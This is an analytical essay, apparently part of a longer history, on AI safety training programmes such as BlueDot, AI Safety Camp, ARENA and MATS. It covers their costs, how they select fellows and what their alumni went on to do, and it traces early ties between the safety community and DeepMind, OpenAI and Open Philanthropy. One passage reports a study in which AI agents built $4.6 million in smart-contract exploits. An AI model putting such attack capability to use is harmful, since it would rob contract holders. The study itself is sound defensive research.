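BlueDot often reports its results as the number of careers changed, and its best-known figure comes from the 2022 alignment course. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, the organisers received 450 applications and offered 342 places. They judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 they searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blogs, surveyed alumni, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time. They reported this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is closer to 36%.

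The 342 people all received an offer, but in 2022 the organisers often didn't know who attended or did the reading, so some of the 123 may have barely taken part. The search could also have missed people with no public record of their jobs.

BlueDot tried to estimate how many of the 105 extra people would have joined the field anyway. Eighty-five had already said they wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot compared their earlier plans with what they did later and concluded that most would not be in the field without the course, though its final estimate counts all 20.

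This is more careful than crediting the course for every alumnus, but it still depends on application forms and on what alumni remembered two years later. ChatGPT came out during those two years and made many people think seriously about AI for the first time. BlueDot had 108 unsuccessful applicants, and looking up their careers in the same way would have given at least a rough comparison.

### The cost of a career change

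The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,500 for 342 people. The cost of each extra person in the field depends on how many would have joined without it:

cost per extra person = programme cost ÷ (people who changed career × share who would not have done so otherwise)

| Share who would have changed career anyway | Extra people | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | £1,433 |
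| Half | 52.5 | £2,866 |
| 81% (using BlueDot's estimate of 20) | 20 | £7,524 |
| 95% | 5.25 | £28,663 |

If half of those who changed career would have done so anyway, the cost per additional career change doubles. It rises much faster as the share approaches 100%, so a small error in estimating that share can matter more than a large error in the budget. Even the highest figure in the table is modest for adding someone to a field for several years, if they do useful work.

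The calculation leaves out the benefit of helping people start sooner. If the course brought the other 85 people into the field six months earlier on average, it added more than 42 years of work. The calculation also leaves out the participants' own time and the cost of any later training. Someone who took BlueDot's course and then attended ARENA and the MATS fellowship could count as a success for all three. If each programme divides only its own budget by the number of people it helped, each will seem cheaper than the whole route those people took.

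### AI Safety Camp

At AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, newcomers learn by joining a research project. Anyone can apply to lead one. Project leaders write a plan, with help from the organisers if they need it, and the camp finds them a team that works online and part-time. In early 2024 the ninth camp had 130 participants in 26 projects, on subjects ranging from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits.

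Many of the camp's project leaders are not established researchers. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, argued that leading a project you have planned yourself is easier than general mentoring. The camp requires leaders to do a good part of the work themselves. Accepting such leaders lets the camp take far more people than a programme that relies on well-known mentors, but a beginner can spend months on a bad idea with nobody experienced enough to notice.

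Linsefors accepted almost any project whose leader had a reasonable plan and could explain how it might reduce AI risk, because she thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had come up with yet. Her co-organiser, Remmelt Ellen, believed that aligning AGI was impossible and chose only projects meant to stop AI development.

The two ran the ninth camp without funding, and AI Safety Camp warned that it might be the last. Running even a minimal version the following year would require donors to pledge at least $28,000. One critic thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse. He pointed out that only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021, and that neither had appeared at a leading conference. He also worried that Ellen, who kept promoting the work of a writer the critic considered a crank, could not tell good research from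 bad.

A former participant, who had just given the camp €5,000, replied that the list contained only eight papers, so publications had never been a good measure of the camp's success. He was continuing his camp project at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, and thought he might never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp. He believed that four of the six people on his team had attended a camp. Linsefors added that the list left out everything alumni published later.

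Oliver Habryka of LessWrong had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought the project leaders for a later one were much worse. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but in the end recommended against a grant. The alumni's stories do little to rebut his criticism, since they mostly concern the camps he thought well of. It would have been more useful to know what people from the 2022 and 2023 camps went on to do.

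The organisers had paid a research firm, Arb Research, to study the camp's results, and they quoted its preliminary estimate of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The critic objected that the study was not independent and that counting researchers was misleading, because a few of them do most of the valuable work. The former participant agreed that an independent study would be better, but asked who would have paid for one. He also said the study consisted mostly of asking alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. It therefore has much the same weakness as BlueDot's study, but the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because BlueDot counted everyone working on AI safety, not only researchers.

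Another past participant guessed that MATS cost about fifty times as much as the camp. He had found MATS more valuable, but thought the camp easily justified its cost because it let people with jobs or studies try out research. Despite the warning, AI Safety Camp ran a tenth camp and later appealed for money for an eleventh.

### From Redwood's bootcamp to ARENA

A person can finish BlueDot's course without writing any code. Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit in Berkeley, started the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp in the winter of 2021–22 for people who needed to learn the practical side. Participants spent three weeks programming and built language models from basic parts. Redwood ran the bootcamp again in 2022. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, had previously recruited programmers for MIRI.

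Callum McDougall then founded the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which adapted Redwood's exercises and now takes place in London. Participants work in pairs, with teaching assistants nearby, for four or five weeks:

- In an optional first week, they learn the basics of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI.
- They then study how a language model works inside. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", for example, they look for the parts of the model that lead it to choose "Mary".
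- In the reinforcement learning week, they train agents through reward and apply human feedback to a language model.
- The next week, they write tests for dangerous abilities and build an AI agent to take them.
- They spend the last week on a project and on looking for jobs.

ARENA asked participants in May and June 2026 to rate their skills out of ten before and after the course. Their average for understanding a model's internal workings rose from 3.7 to 6.4. They guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken nearly ten weeks, but that the week on testing would have taken only 1.3 weeks, so ARENA saved them little time on that part.

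One participant thought ARENA's main benefit was that its structure got them to do the learning at all. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports a similar view among people on its part-time programme, which teaches the same material on Saturdays. On average, they put their chance of finishing the material alone at 42%. ARENA's exercises are public, so much of what a bootcamp adds may be people to study with and a timetable.

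ARENA costs much more per person than a reading course, though it says it keeps the cost down by covering travel and accommodation but not a stipend. It has not published a cost per participant, but its grants allow a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 shortly before a round with 33 participants, or about £7,500 each. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records the next grant, of £817,200. If that grant paid for the three rounds from April 2025 to February 2026, which had 84 participants in total, it comes to about £9,700 each. Both estimates are too high if some of the money went on other work, and too low if other donors contributed.

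ARENA surveyed its participants on the last day of each round:

| Round | Applications | Participants | Had AI safety work arranged | Looking for it or planning to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | no figure | 33 | 4 | 24 |
| April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 8 | 19 |
| January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | none reported | 28 |
| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 6 | 19 |

ARENA can't take much credit for the jobs its participants had arranged. Most of the eight people with work arranged in spring 2025 had their offers before they arrived, as did all six in summer 2026. In the latest round, two people were being considered for jobs they had heard about or applied for because of ARENA. Most of the rest had only begun to look for work by the last day, so it was too early to judge their results.

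ARENA reports that its alumni have gone on to organisations including MATS, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but this doesn't show how many did. ARENA also selects people partly for how likely they are to work on AI safety, and advertises mainly where such people will see it. This is reasonable, because the skills it teaches would also help someone make AI more powerful. But selecting people this way makes a high success rate weaker evidence that the teaching mattered.

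### More applicants than posts or mentors

Some people in the field complain that these programmes train more juniors than it can employ or supervise. ARENA made 30 offers from 571 applications in its latest round, or one for every 19, and GovAI's fellowship is much harder to get into. These figures exaggerate the surplus, because the same person can apply to many programmes and some applicants are unsuitable. But BlueDot has taught over 10,000 people, and the field had only about 1,100 full-time posts in the September 2025 tally.

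The comparison looks worse than it is, because many of BlueDot's students took courses on governance or biosecurity, and others wanted to understand the subject without changing jobs. A civil servant who learns about AI risk may do more good by staying in her job. But a shortage of jobs in the field is a serious problem for someone who has given up a salary to retrain.

Linsefors argued that the shortage of mentors came partly from relying on famous ones. After MATS had chosen its mentors, she thought, dozens of other people were able and willing to mentor, and hundreds of newcomers were worth mentoring. She pointed out that some camp participants later got into MATS, so a first rejection didn't show that they lacked ability. Her argument is a good case for having more than one programme, although more programmes wouldn't create jobs for the people who finish them.

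BlueDot responds by helping people create some of those jobs. It advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve instead of from the jobs on offer. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to change career or start a project. A grant may suit an experienced person with a clear plan, but a recent graduate is less likely to be able to run an organisation, and may be looking for work again when the money runs out.

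The other complaint is that the programmes mostly look for researchers, when the field also needs people who can manage them and run organisations. A good manager who does not program well will not pass ARENA's coding test, for example. GovAI's new track for operations and programme management is meant to help with this.

BlueDot's early courses also needed people to manage them. Erwan listed many mistakes from the summer of 2021, and put his failure to build a proper team first. In 2022, two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one worked full-time for three months on logistics. BlueDot has since automated most of that work and pays people to lead several discussion groups each. It can now teach more newcomers with fewer organisers, but the organisations those newcomers hope to join still need managers.

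## The MATS research fellowship

People who finish these courses and camps often apply next to MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers spend about three months on a research project under an experienced mentor. An analyst who traced fellows' careers found that 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme for newcomers, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. More than 527 people had trained at MATS by August 2026, according to its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. That is nearly half the number of full-time posts in the September 2025 tally of the field, so whom MATS admits and what they study matter a good deal.

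### From a Stanford trial to three cohorts a year

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a university group, began a trial of the programme in late 2021. Evan Hubinger, who had tested the first version of BlueDot's syllabus earlier that year, supervised the trial. MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". In a LessWrong discussion during the trial, the organisers explained that by "theory" they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. One reader replied that they would be more interested in work on today's AI systems.

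The second cohort met in Berkeley in the summer of 2022. Its mentors included Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute. For the third cohort, SERI added Nate Soares, Andrew Critch, Owain Evans, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety. People who had founded or worked at the older organisations were now supervising beginners in a programme that none of those organisations ran.

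Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the trial and, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, another $1,008,127 for the second cohort. It then gave $2,047,268 for the third, which had 58 scholars and 17 mentors according to *Marius Hobbhahn*, MATS's profile of one of that winter's scholars. If the grant covered the whole cost, it came to about $35,300 per scholar, several times the rough estimates for ARENA. The fourth grant was only $428,942, but Open Philanthropy also funded a second organisation, AI Safety Support, for the same cohort, so the drop does not mean that the programme shrank.

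MATS later became an independent charity. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest until then, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That September it started its first autumn cohort, which brought the total to three cohorts a year. MATS now stands for "Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security".

### How a fellow spends the twelve weeks

Fellows in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, along with a private room, meals and travel. For 120 people, the stipends and computing budgets alone come to $3.24 million. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS raised the stipend to $19,200 and doubled the computing budget to $24,000. Most fellows work in a shared office in Berkeley, and some work in London.

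Fellows usually settle on a project in the first few weeks, but the process depends on the mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives several examples. Abram Demski, a co-author of "Embedded Agency", planned to spend an hour a week with each fellow, hold a two-hour group meeting and agree on a topic by the second week. The Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, gives fellows desks in its office. A large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere begins with a session where dozens of researchers pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch ideas, and have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences.

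Each fellow has a research manager as well as a mentor. Research managers meet most fellows weekly, help when a project stalls, comment on plans and assist with grant applications. MATS introduced a coaching team in winter 2022–23 and turned it into research management a year later. Experienced mentors are scarce, and a manager can take over the parts of supervision that don't require expertise in the mentor's subject. Most scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort told MATS that something other than mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme, while 38% chose mentorship.

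Fellows write a research plan partway through and present a poster at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Staff decide based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review. About three-quarters of fellows continue (75 of 98 in one recent cohort), and MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme.

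The fellows' research varies widely. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues published a way to read a language model's internal activity. An artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't give it one label. Cunningham's team trained a second network to re-express the model's activity using many more features than the model has neurons, with only a few active at a time. They found these features easier to interpret than those from other methods. In 2025 fellows from MATS and Anthropic's own fellowship tested whether AI agents could steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The agents developed attacks worth $4.6 million against contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Companies can use this result to improve their defences, but thieves can also learn from it that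 the method works.

### Choosing about 120 people from 2,200

Until 2025 each mentor reviewed applications independently. For summer 2026 MATS scored applicants centrally before mentors saw them. The most detailed account is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website of 31 analyses that apparently draws on MATS's internal records. MATS's own pages support the site's overall numbers, giving the same cohort size and a selection rate of 4–7%, but they don't confirm the scoring formula. The site's exact figures are provisional because some of them differ between pages. For example, the number of applicants on one track who reached mentors is 638 on one page and 791 on others.

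*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of the site's pages, describes the process:

1. 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which left 1,991.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. MATS used the scores to cut the number to 804, including the 638 on the "empirical" track, for people who run experiments on AI systems.
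3. These applicants chose particular mentors to apply to. Mentors took an interest in 519 of them, mostly by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189 as people they would like to supervise.
4. MATS offered places to 126 people, or 5.7% of those who applied, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The automated screen removed about one applicant in ten. The scores had a much larger effect, because mentors considered only the 40% of remaining applicants selected by score. Most applicants wrote the machine-graded answers themselves, because MATS forbids using language models to write applications except in tests that allow it.

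The first form takes an hour or two. Later stages can include interviews, coding assessments and work tests for particular mentors.

### The score and the relevance multiplier

Applicants for the empirical track received a composite score with three parts:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skills = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

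The relevance multiplier depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the research they applied to do. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for an adjacent field and 0.60 for a distant one.

An invented applicant, Maya, scores 3 for research skills, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 3 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Her technical score is 0.50 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.7. The technical and soft-skills parts add 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.245 to her composite score regardless of what she has worked on, and the rest of the score depends on the multiplier.

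| Maya's research experience | Relevance | Research part | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on language models | 1.00 | 1.500 | 2.75 |
| Another area of machine learning | 0.85 | 1.275 | 2.52 |
| Ocean currents | 0.60 | 0.900 | 2.15 |

Applicants who reached the mentors had an average composite of about 2.5. Maya's would be comfortably above that if she had studied language models but well below it if she had studied ocean currents with equal skill. An oceanographer would need a research score of 5 to get the credit that a language-model researcher gets for a 3. The multiplier does not depend on belonging to the AI safety community, and a machine-learning researcher who has never read LessWrong could get the full 1.0. But it favours people who have already found a way to do similar research, perhaps through an earlier programme. MATS says that applicants need no experience in AI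 safety and that it looks for talented people whom traditional routes overlook, but the multiplier works against that aim.

The formula's weights were originally chosen by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* later calculated the weights that would have best predicted the mentors' rankings. Research skills would have counted for 57%, mathematics for 23% and machine-learning engineering for nothing. Given a random applicant whom a mentor ranked and a random applicant whom nobody ranked, the original formula scores the ranked applicant higher about 67% of the time. The fitted formula does so 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With only 65 ranked applicants in the sample, the difference between the two formulas could easily be chance.

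According to the same page, the relevance multipliers were close to the best available, since changing them hardly improved the predictions. That is a good reason to keep them if the goal is to send mentors applicants they will want. But it doesn't show that the oceanographer would do worse research, because mentors may also prefer applicants whose work looks familiar.

Across all applicants to the empirical track, the formula does better, at 82%, according to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. But this figure overstates how well the formula predicts, because the formula caused the result it was predicting. Most low scorers never reached a mentor, so mentors could not rank them.

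One mentor, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models at Google DeepMind, uses a very different method and puts candidates through a trial before choosing his fellows. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised a five-week online programme for about 32 people. Fourteen of his trainees had scored too low to pass the central assessment, yet mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. He had picked them for the trial himself, so he was partly confirming his own judgement. Even so, a month of watching people work seems to have changed how they were judged, and the central score would have rejected those eight. Few mentors could spare the time to do the same for 2,000 applicants.

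### Who did well in the selection

Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not, according to *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. A reference from someone in the field is useful because that person has seen the applicant do similar work, but it is much easier to get in Berkeley or London than in most other places. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to several fellowships with two referees, a professor and the manager of a summer internship at an insurance company. Referees from industries outside AI were associated with the lowest success rate of any type, 4.4%.

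Applicants also had to rank various risks from AI, and MATS scored their answers by how closely they matched a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors ranked 3.8% of the lowest fifth and 15.1% of the highest. The number of safety courses, programmes and similar activities that applicants listed made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked them. Like ARENA, MATS wants people who intend to work on AI safety, and the risk-ranking question is meant to find them. But an applicant can understand the arguments well and still think the reference ranking is wrong. A test that gives points for agreement risks choosing people who already agree, a danger Holden Karnofsky saw at the Singularity Institute.

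About a quarter of applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Repeat applicants may have improved between applications, learned how to fill in the form, or been stronger than average to begin with, because people who came close the first time have more reason to try again.

None of this shows that the people MATS chose became better researchers than others would have. The best evidence comes from mentors' ratings of earlier cohorts. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, predicted quite well who got in but had essentially no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The selection analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may go too far, because nearly everyone admitted had done well on the test, and a test can keep out people who would struggle without distinguishing among those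 who pass. For winter 2027, MATS still planned a coding assessment of three to five hours, along with an assessment of "research taste", or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

All the information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. The ratings are crude, because a mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts while MATS changed how it selected people. This suggests that choosing among strong applicants is partly luck, and that many of the applicants it rejected would have done about as well.

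### What became of the alumni

MATS's best-known claim is that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and about 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. In autumn 2025, MATS said both figures covered only people who had finished before 2025. Its next announcement left out this limit and did not explain how the figures were calculated. By November 2026, the programme's website gave the share working in AI safety as 75%, for alumni from before 2026. The share may have fallen because some people left the field, or because newer cohorts included more people who had not yet found a job.

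The selection analysis includes results from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, to which 123 alumni replied. MATS had supported 446 fellows by the end of that year, so roughly 28% of them answered. Suppose that 80% of those who replied, or 98 people, worked in AI safety:

- If none of the other 323 did, the true share would be 22%.
- If all of them did, it would be 94%.
- If they were half as likely to as the people who replied, it would be 51%.

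The first two cases are very unlikely, but the third is plausible, because people who have left a field have little reason to fill in its surveys. MATS may have based its 80% figure on other records, such as public profiles, which would cover more people and narrow the range.

The survey's timing also makes the results look better. Of the 106 replies analysed, 33 came from the summer 2025 cohort, whose members had only just finished the main programme or had gone on to the extension. MATS was still paying those on the extension to do safety research, so they would naturally report working in AI safety.

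A more basic problem is that the survey's table of results is not good evidence of where alumni work. On its percentages, about 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. Some people could be in both groups, since Anthropic could be described as either, but the table also shows all 18 of the most recent entrants to the extension working at frontier labs, which is hard to believe. The accompanying text gives a lower range for AI safety organisations, from 50% to over 80%. Some of the answers were probably misread in the analysis.

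The text and the table also disagree about why MATS helped. According to the text, alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger CV, and mentioned skills less often. The table gives these numbers:

| What alumni credited | Number |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
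| Something else | 6 |

Skills were the most common answer, with 32 mentions, so the text is wrong about the order. Its order is easier to defend if the CV, the connections and the reference are counted together as ways of becoming known to employers, since they have 75 mentions combined. Those mentions come from fewer than 75 people, though, because some alumni must have chosen more than one answer. The difference between gaining skills and becoming known matters because better skills add something to the field, whereas a better CV may only move a fellow ahead of another candidate.

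After the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors thought that 77% of the scholars they assessed could publish a paper at a leading conference within a year, 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team and 16% could found an organisation. These figures are the opinions of researchers about the abilities of scholars they had trained. Comparing them with what the scholars did in 2024 would show how good the mentors' judgement was.

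Following up rejected applicants would be more useful still, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* lists the counterfactual effect of fellowships among the questions its data might one day help answer. MATS is unusually well placed to try. The 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list narrowly missed out, since mentors had ranked them and wanted to work with them. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 60% of those 63 were working in the field three years later, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Adding other cohorts would narrow the margin. The comparison would have to allow for those on the waiting list who took up places that others declined or got in on a later attempt.

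The headline figures also do not show what the remaining quarter of alumni do. Some will be studying or will have returned to their old professions. Those who went on to make AI more capable matter most, because critics of recruiting for AI safety fear that result. The survey's "frontier lab" category does not show how many there are, because it includes both people who test models for deception and people who make the next models more capable.

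### The organisations they founded

MATS said in January 2026 that its alumni had started more than 30 organisations and research teams. The best known is Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was in the winter 2022–23 cohort and has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to know and trust one another, and that at MATS they could watch each other work for months without committing to anything.

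Hobbhahn's testimony is stronger than most because he describes how the programme made the difference. He had already started or finished a doctorate in machine learning and had done alignment research on his own, so he might well have worked in the field anyway, but in some other organisation. AI Safety Camp's organisers searched their own alumni records and found six people at Apollo, including two co-founders, so both programmes deserve some credit.

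While at MATS, Jesse Hoogland, from the same cohort, became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organise two conferences on the subject and now runs Timaeus, which studies it. Thomas Larsen attended two cohorts, worked at MIRI, then left to start the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He later joined the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, tested GPT-4 before its release, then co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated tool for finding flaws in AI systems. Other alumni founded Leap Labs, Simplex and Theorem.

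MATS chose these examples for its own website, and new organisations often fail, so the total of 30 would be more informative with a record of how many still exist and what they have achieved. But even a few successful organisations could be worth more to the field than the same number of individual researchers, because each creates jobs, which the field lacks, and sometimes new mentors. Hobbhahn has since returned to MATS as a mentor. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in 2023, joined Anthropic and has supervised later cohorts.

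### What newcomers learn to study

The trial in 2021 was for people who wanted to do theory. Five years later, most applicants wanted to run experiments.

| Track, summer 2026 | Applied | Reached mentors | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 |

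Of the 126 people with offers, 107 (85%) had chosen the empirical track. People could choose several tracks, so the rows overlap, and they did not necessarily end up working on the tracks they chose. More than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, according to a guess in one guide to these programmes, so MATS seems to be training newcomers for jobs that already exist. That is good for the fellows but less good for the field if the most important problems are ones that few people currently study, because newcomers with unusual interests will find few mentors to apply to.

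Better language models probably explain much of this change, but donors also had some influence. MATS staff have acknowledged that their choice of mentors depends partly on their funders' preferences. They said they largely agreed with those preferences but wanted other donors so that they could support more speculative research. Their account is more direct evidence of a funder's influence than the general shift from mathematics to experiments, because they chose the mentors themselves.

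MATS has also begun to train people who don't intend to do research. People in AI safety broadly agree that research is not the field's most neglected career, according to *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to start or run organisations, and another on biological risks. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists the founding track's mentors for winter 2027, including Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, Rosie Campbell of Eleos and Alex Holness-Tofts of Resolution, a new alignment laboratory funded by Coefficient Giving.

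## Links with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now supply some of MATS's mentors and hire some of its fellows. Their links with the people who warned about superintelligence are much older than the fellowship. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. Open Philanthropy had a seat on OpenAI's board, and Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's early donors, led an early funding round for Anthropic.

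### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit about how neuroscience might help people build AGI. His opening slide showed the logo of DeepMind, a company that nobody had mentioned in public before. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had tried for a year to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference.

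*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) credits Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis to Thiel. It describes a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, where Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under 14, planned to get Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Millicosm's *Book Review*, a summary of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction and adds that Hassabis met him through Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder.

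Thiel and his firm supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. At the 2009 Summit he had said his biggest worry was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, so he does not seem to have invested out of fear. The Summit brought together people who wanted superintelligence soon and people who dreaded it.

Tallinn had almost the opposite motive. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) traces his concern to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. He has said he missed DeepMind's first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also joined its board. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning a company funded by worried investors would need less from indifferent ones. This works if the company wants a fixed amount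 of money, but if it will take whatever it is offered, a worried investor only helps it grow faster unless he can also influence what it does.

Over lunch at SpaceX, Elon Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow them there. This worry was new to Musk, who later invested in DeepMind.

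By the end of 2012 Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million to $650 million, depending on the account. The founders turned down the higher offer, which is good evidence that they cared about the conditions. It is harder to judge how well the conditions worked. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that a contract gave an ethics board legal control of any AGI, but the companies did not name the board's members.

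Hassabis ran DeepMind day to day for more than twelve years after the sale. In August 2026 Google announced that he was handing over that role, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). By then he was calling the present "the foothills of the singularity".

### The emails before OpenAI

Musk's investment in DeepMind gave him no control once Google owned it. In July 2015 he argued about AI with Larry Page, Google's chief executive, at a birthday party in California. Page thought digital minds should compete with human ones and the best should win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI launched at the end of the year.

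Altman had suggested a laboratory to Musk before the quarrel, so the quarrel does not fully explain why OpenAI began. In a message of 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit.

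He argued that the danger of AI was a reason to build it. This argument depends on a newcomer being more careful than the existing companies and not making them hurry. The Future of Humanity Institute's model of an AI race suggests why the second condition might fail, since a new laboratory could make everyone less careful even if it was intended to make the outcome safer.

OpenAI's founders discussed how to control the laboratory. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* describes a plan for a small team led by five people, including Musk and Altman. Altman also wanted to separate what staff earned from the work itself, to avoid conflicts of interest. Musk agreed. In another exchange, from the trial exhibits The Verge published, Musk called governance "critical" and said he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction.

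They were less sure about the legal form. OpenAI's account of its dispute with Musk quotes him suggesting on 20 November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. But the exhibits include an exchange from the same month in which he proposed an independent non-profit that would spread strong AI widely. The emails are better evidence than either side's later statements, though each side has a reason to select emails that help its case in the lawsuit.

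A commenter on *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong collection of messages from the lawsuit, says that Musk and Altman, who had both praised *Superintelligence*, each met Nick Bostrom at least once in 2015. In an email that May, Altman expressed the same concern as the book about who builds advanced AI first, though rivalry with Google could also explain this.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

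Open Philanthropy did not fund OpenAI's launch, and at first it disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely. Distributing AI may help if the main danger is that one company or government will control everything, but if the main danger is accidents or misuse, sharing a powerful system gives more people the chance to cause a disaster. By early 2017 OpenAI's public statements had moved towards keeping some work secure, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

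In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but the grant was for general support, so OpenAI could also spend it on making AI more capable.

Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined top researchers, leading work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do, as well as analysis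 of future policy problems and good basic research.

Karnofsky also had close personal ties to OpenAI. He lived with two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships and said it had consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. Readers could take the ties into account, but Karnofsky was still assessing the employer of people close to him.

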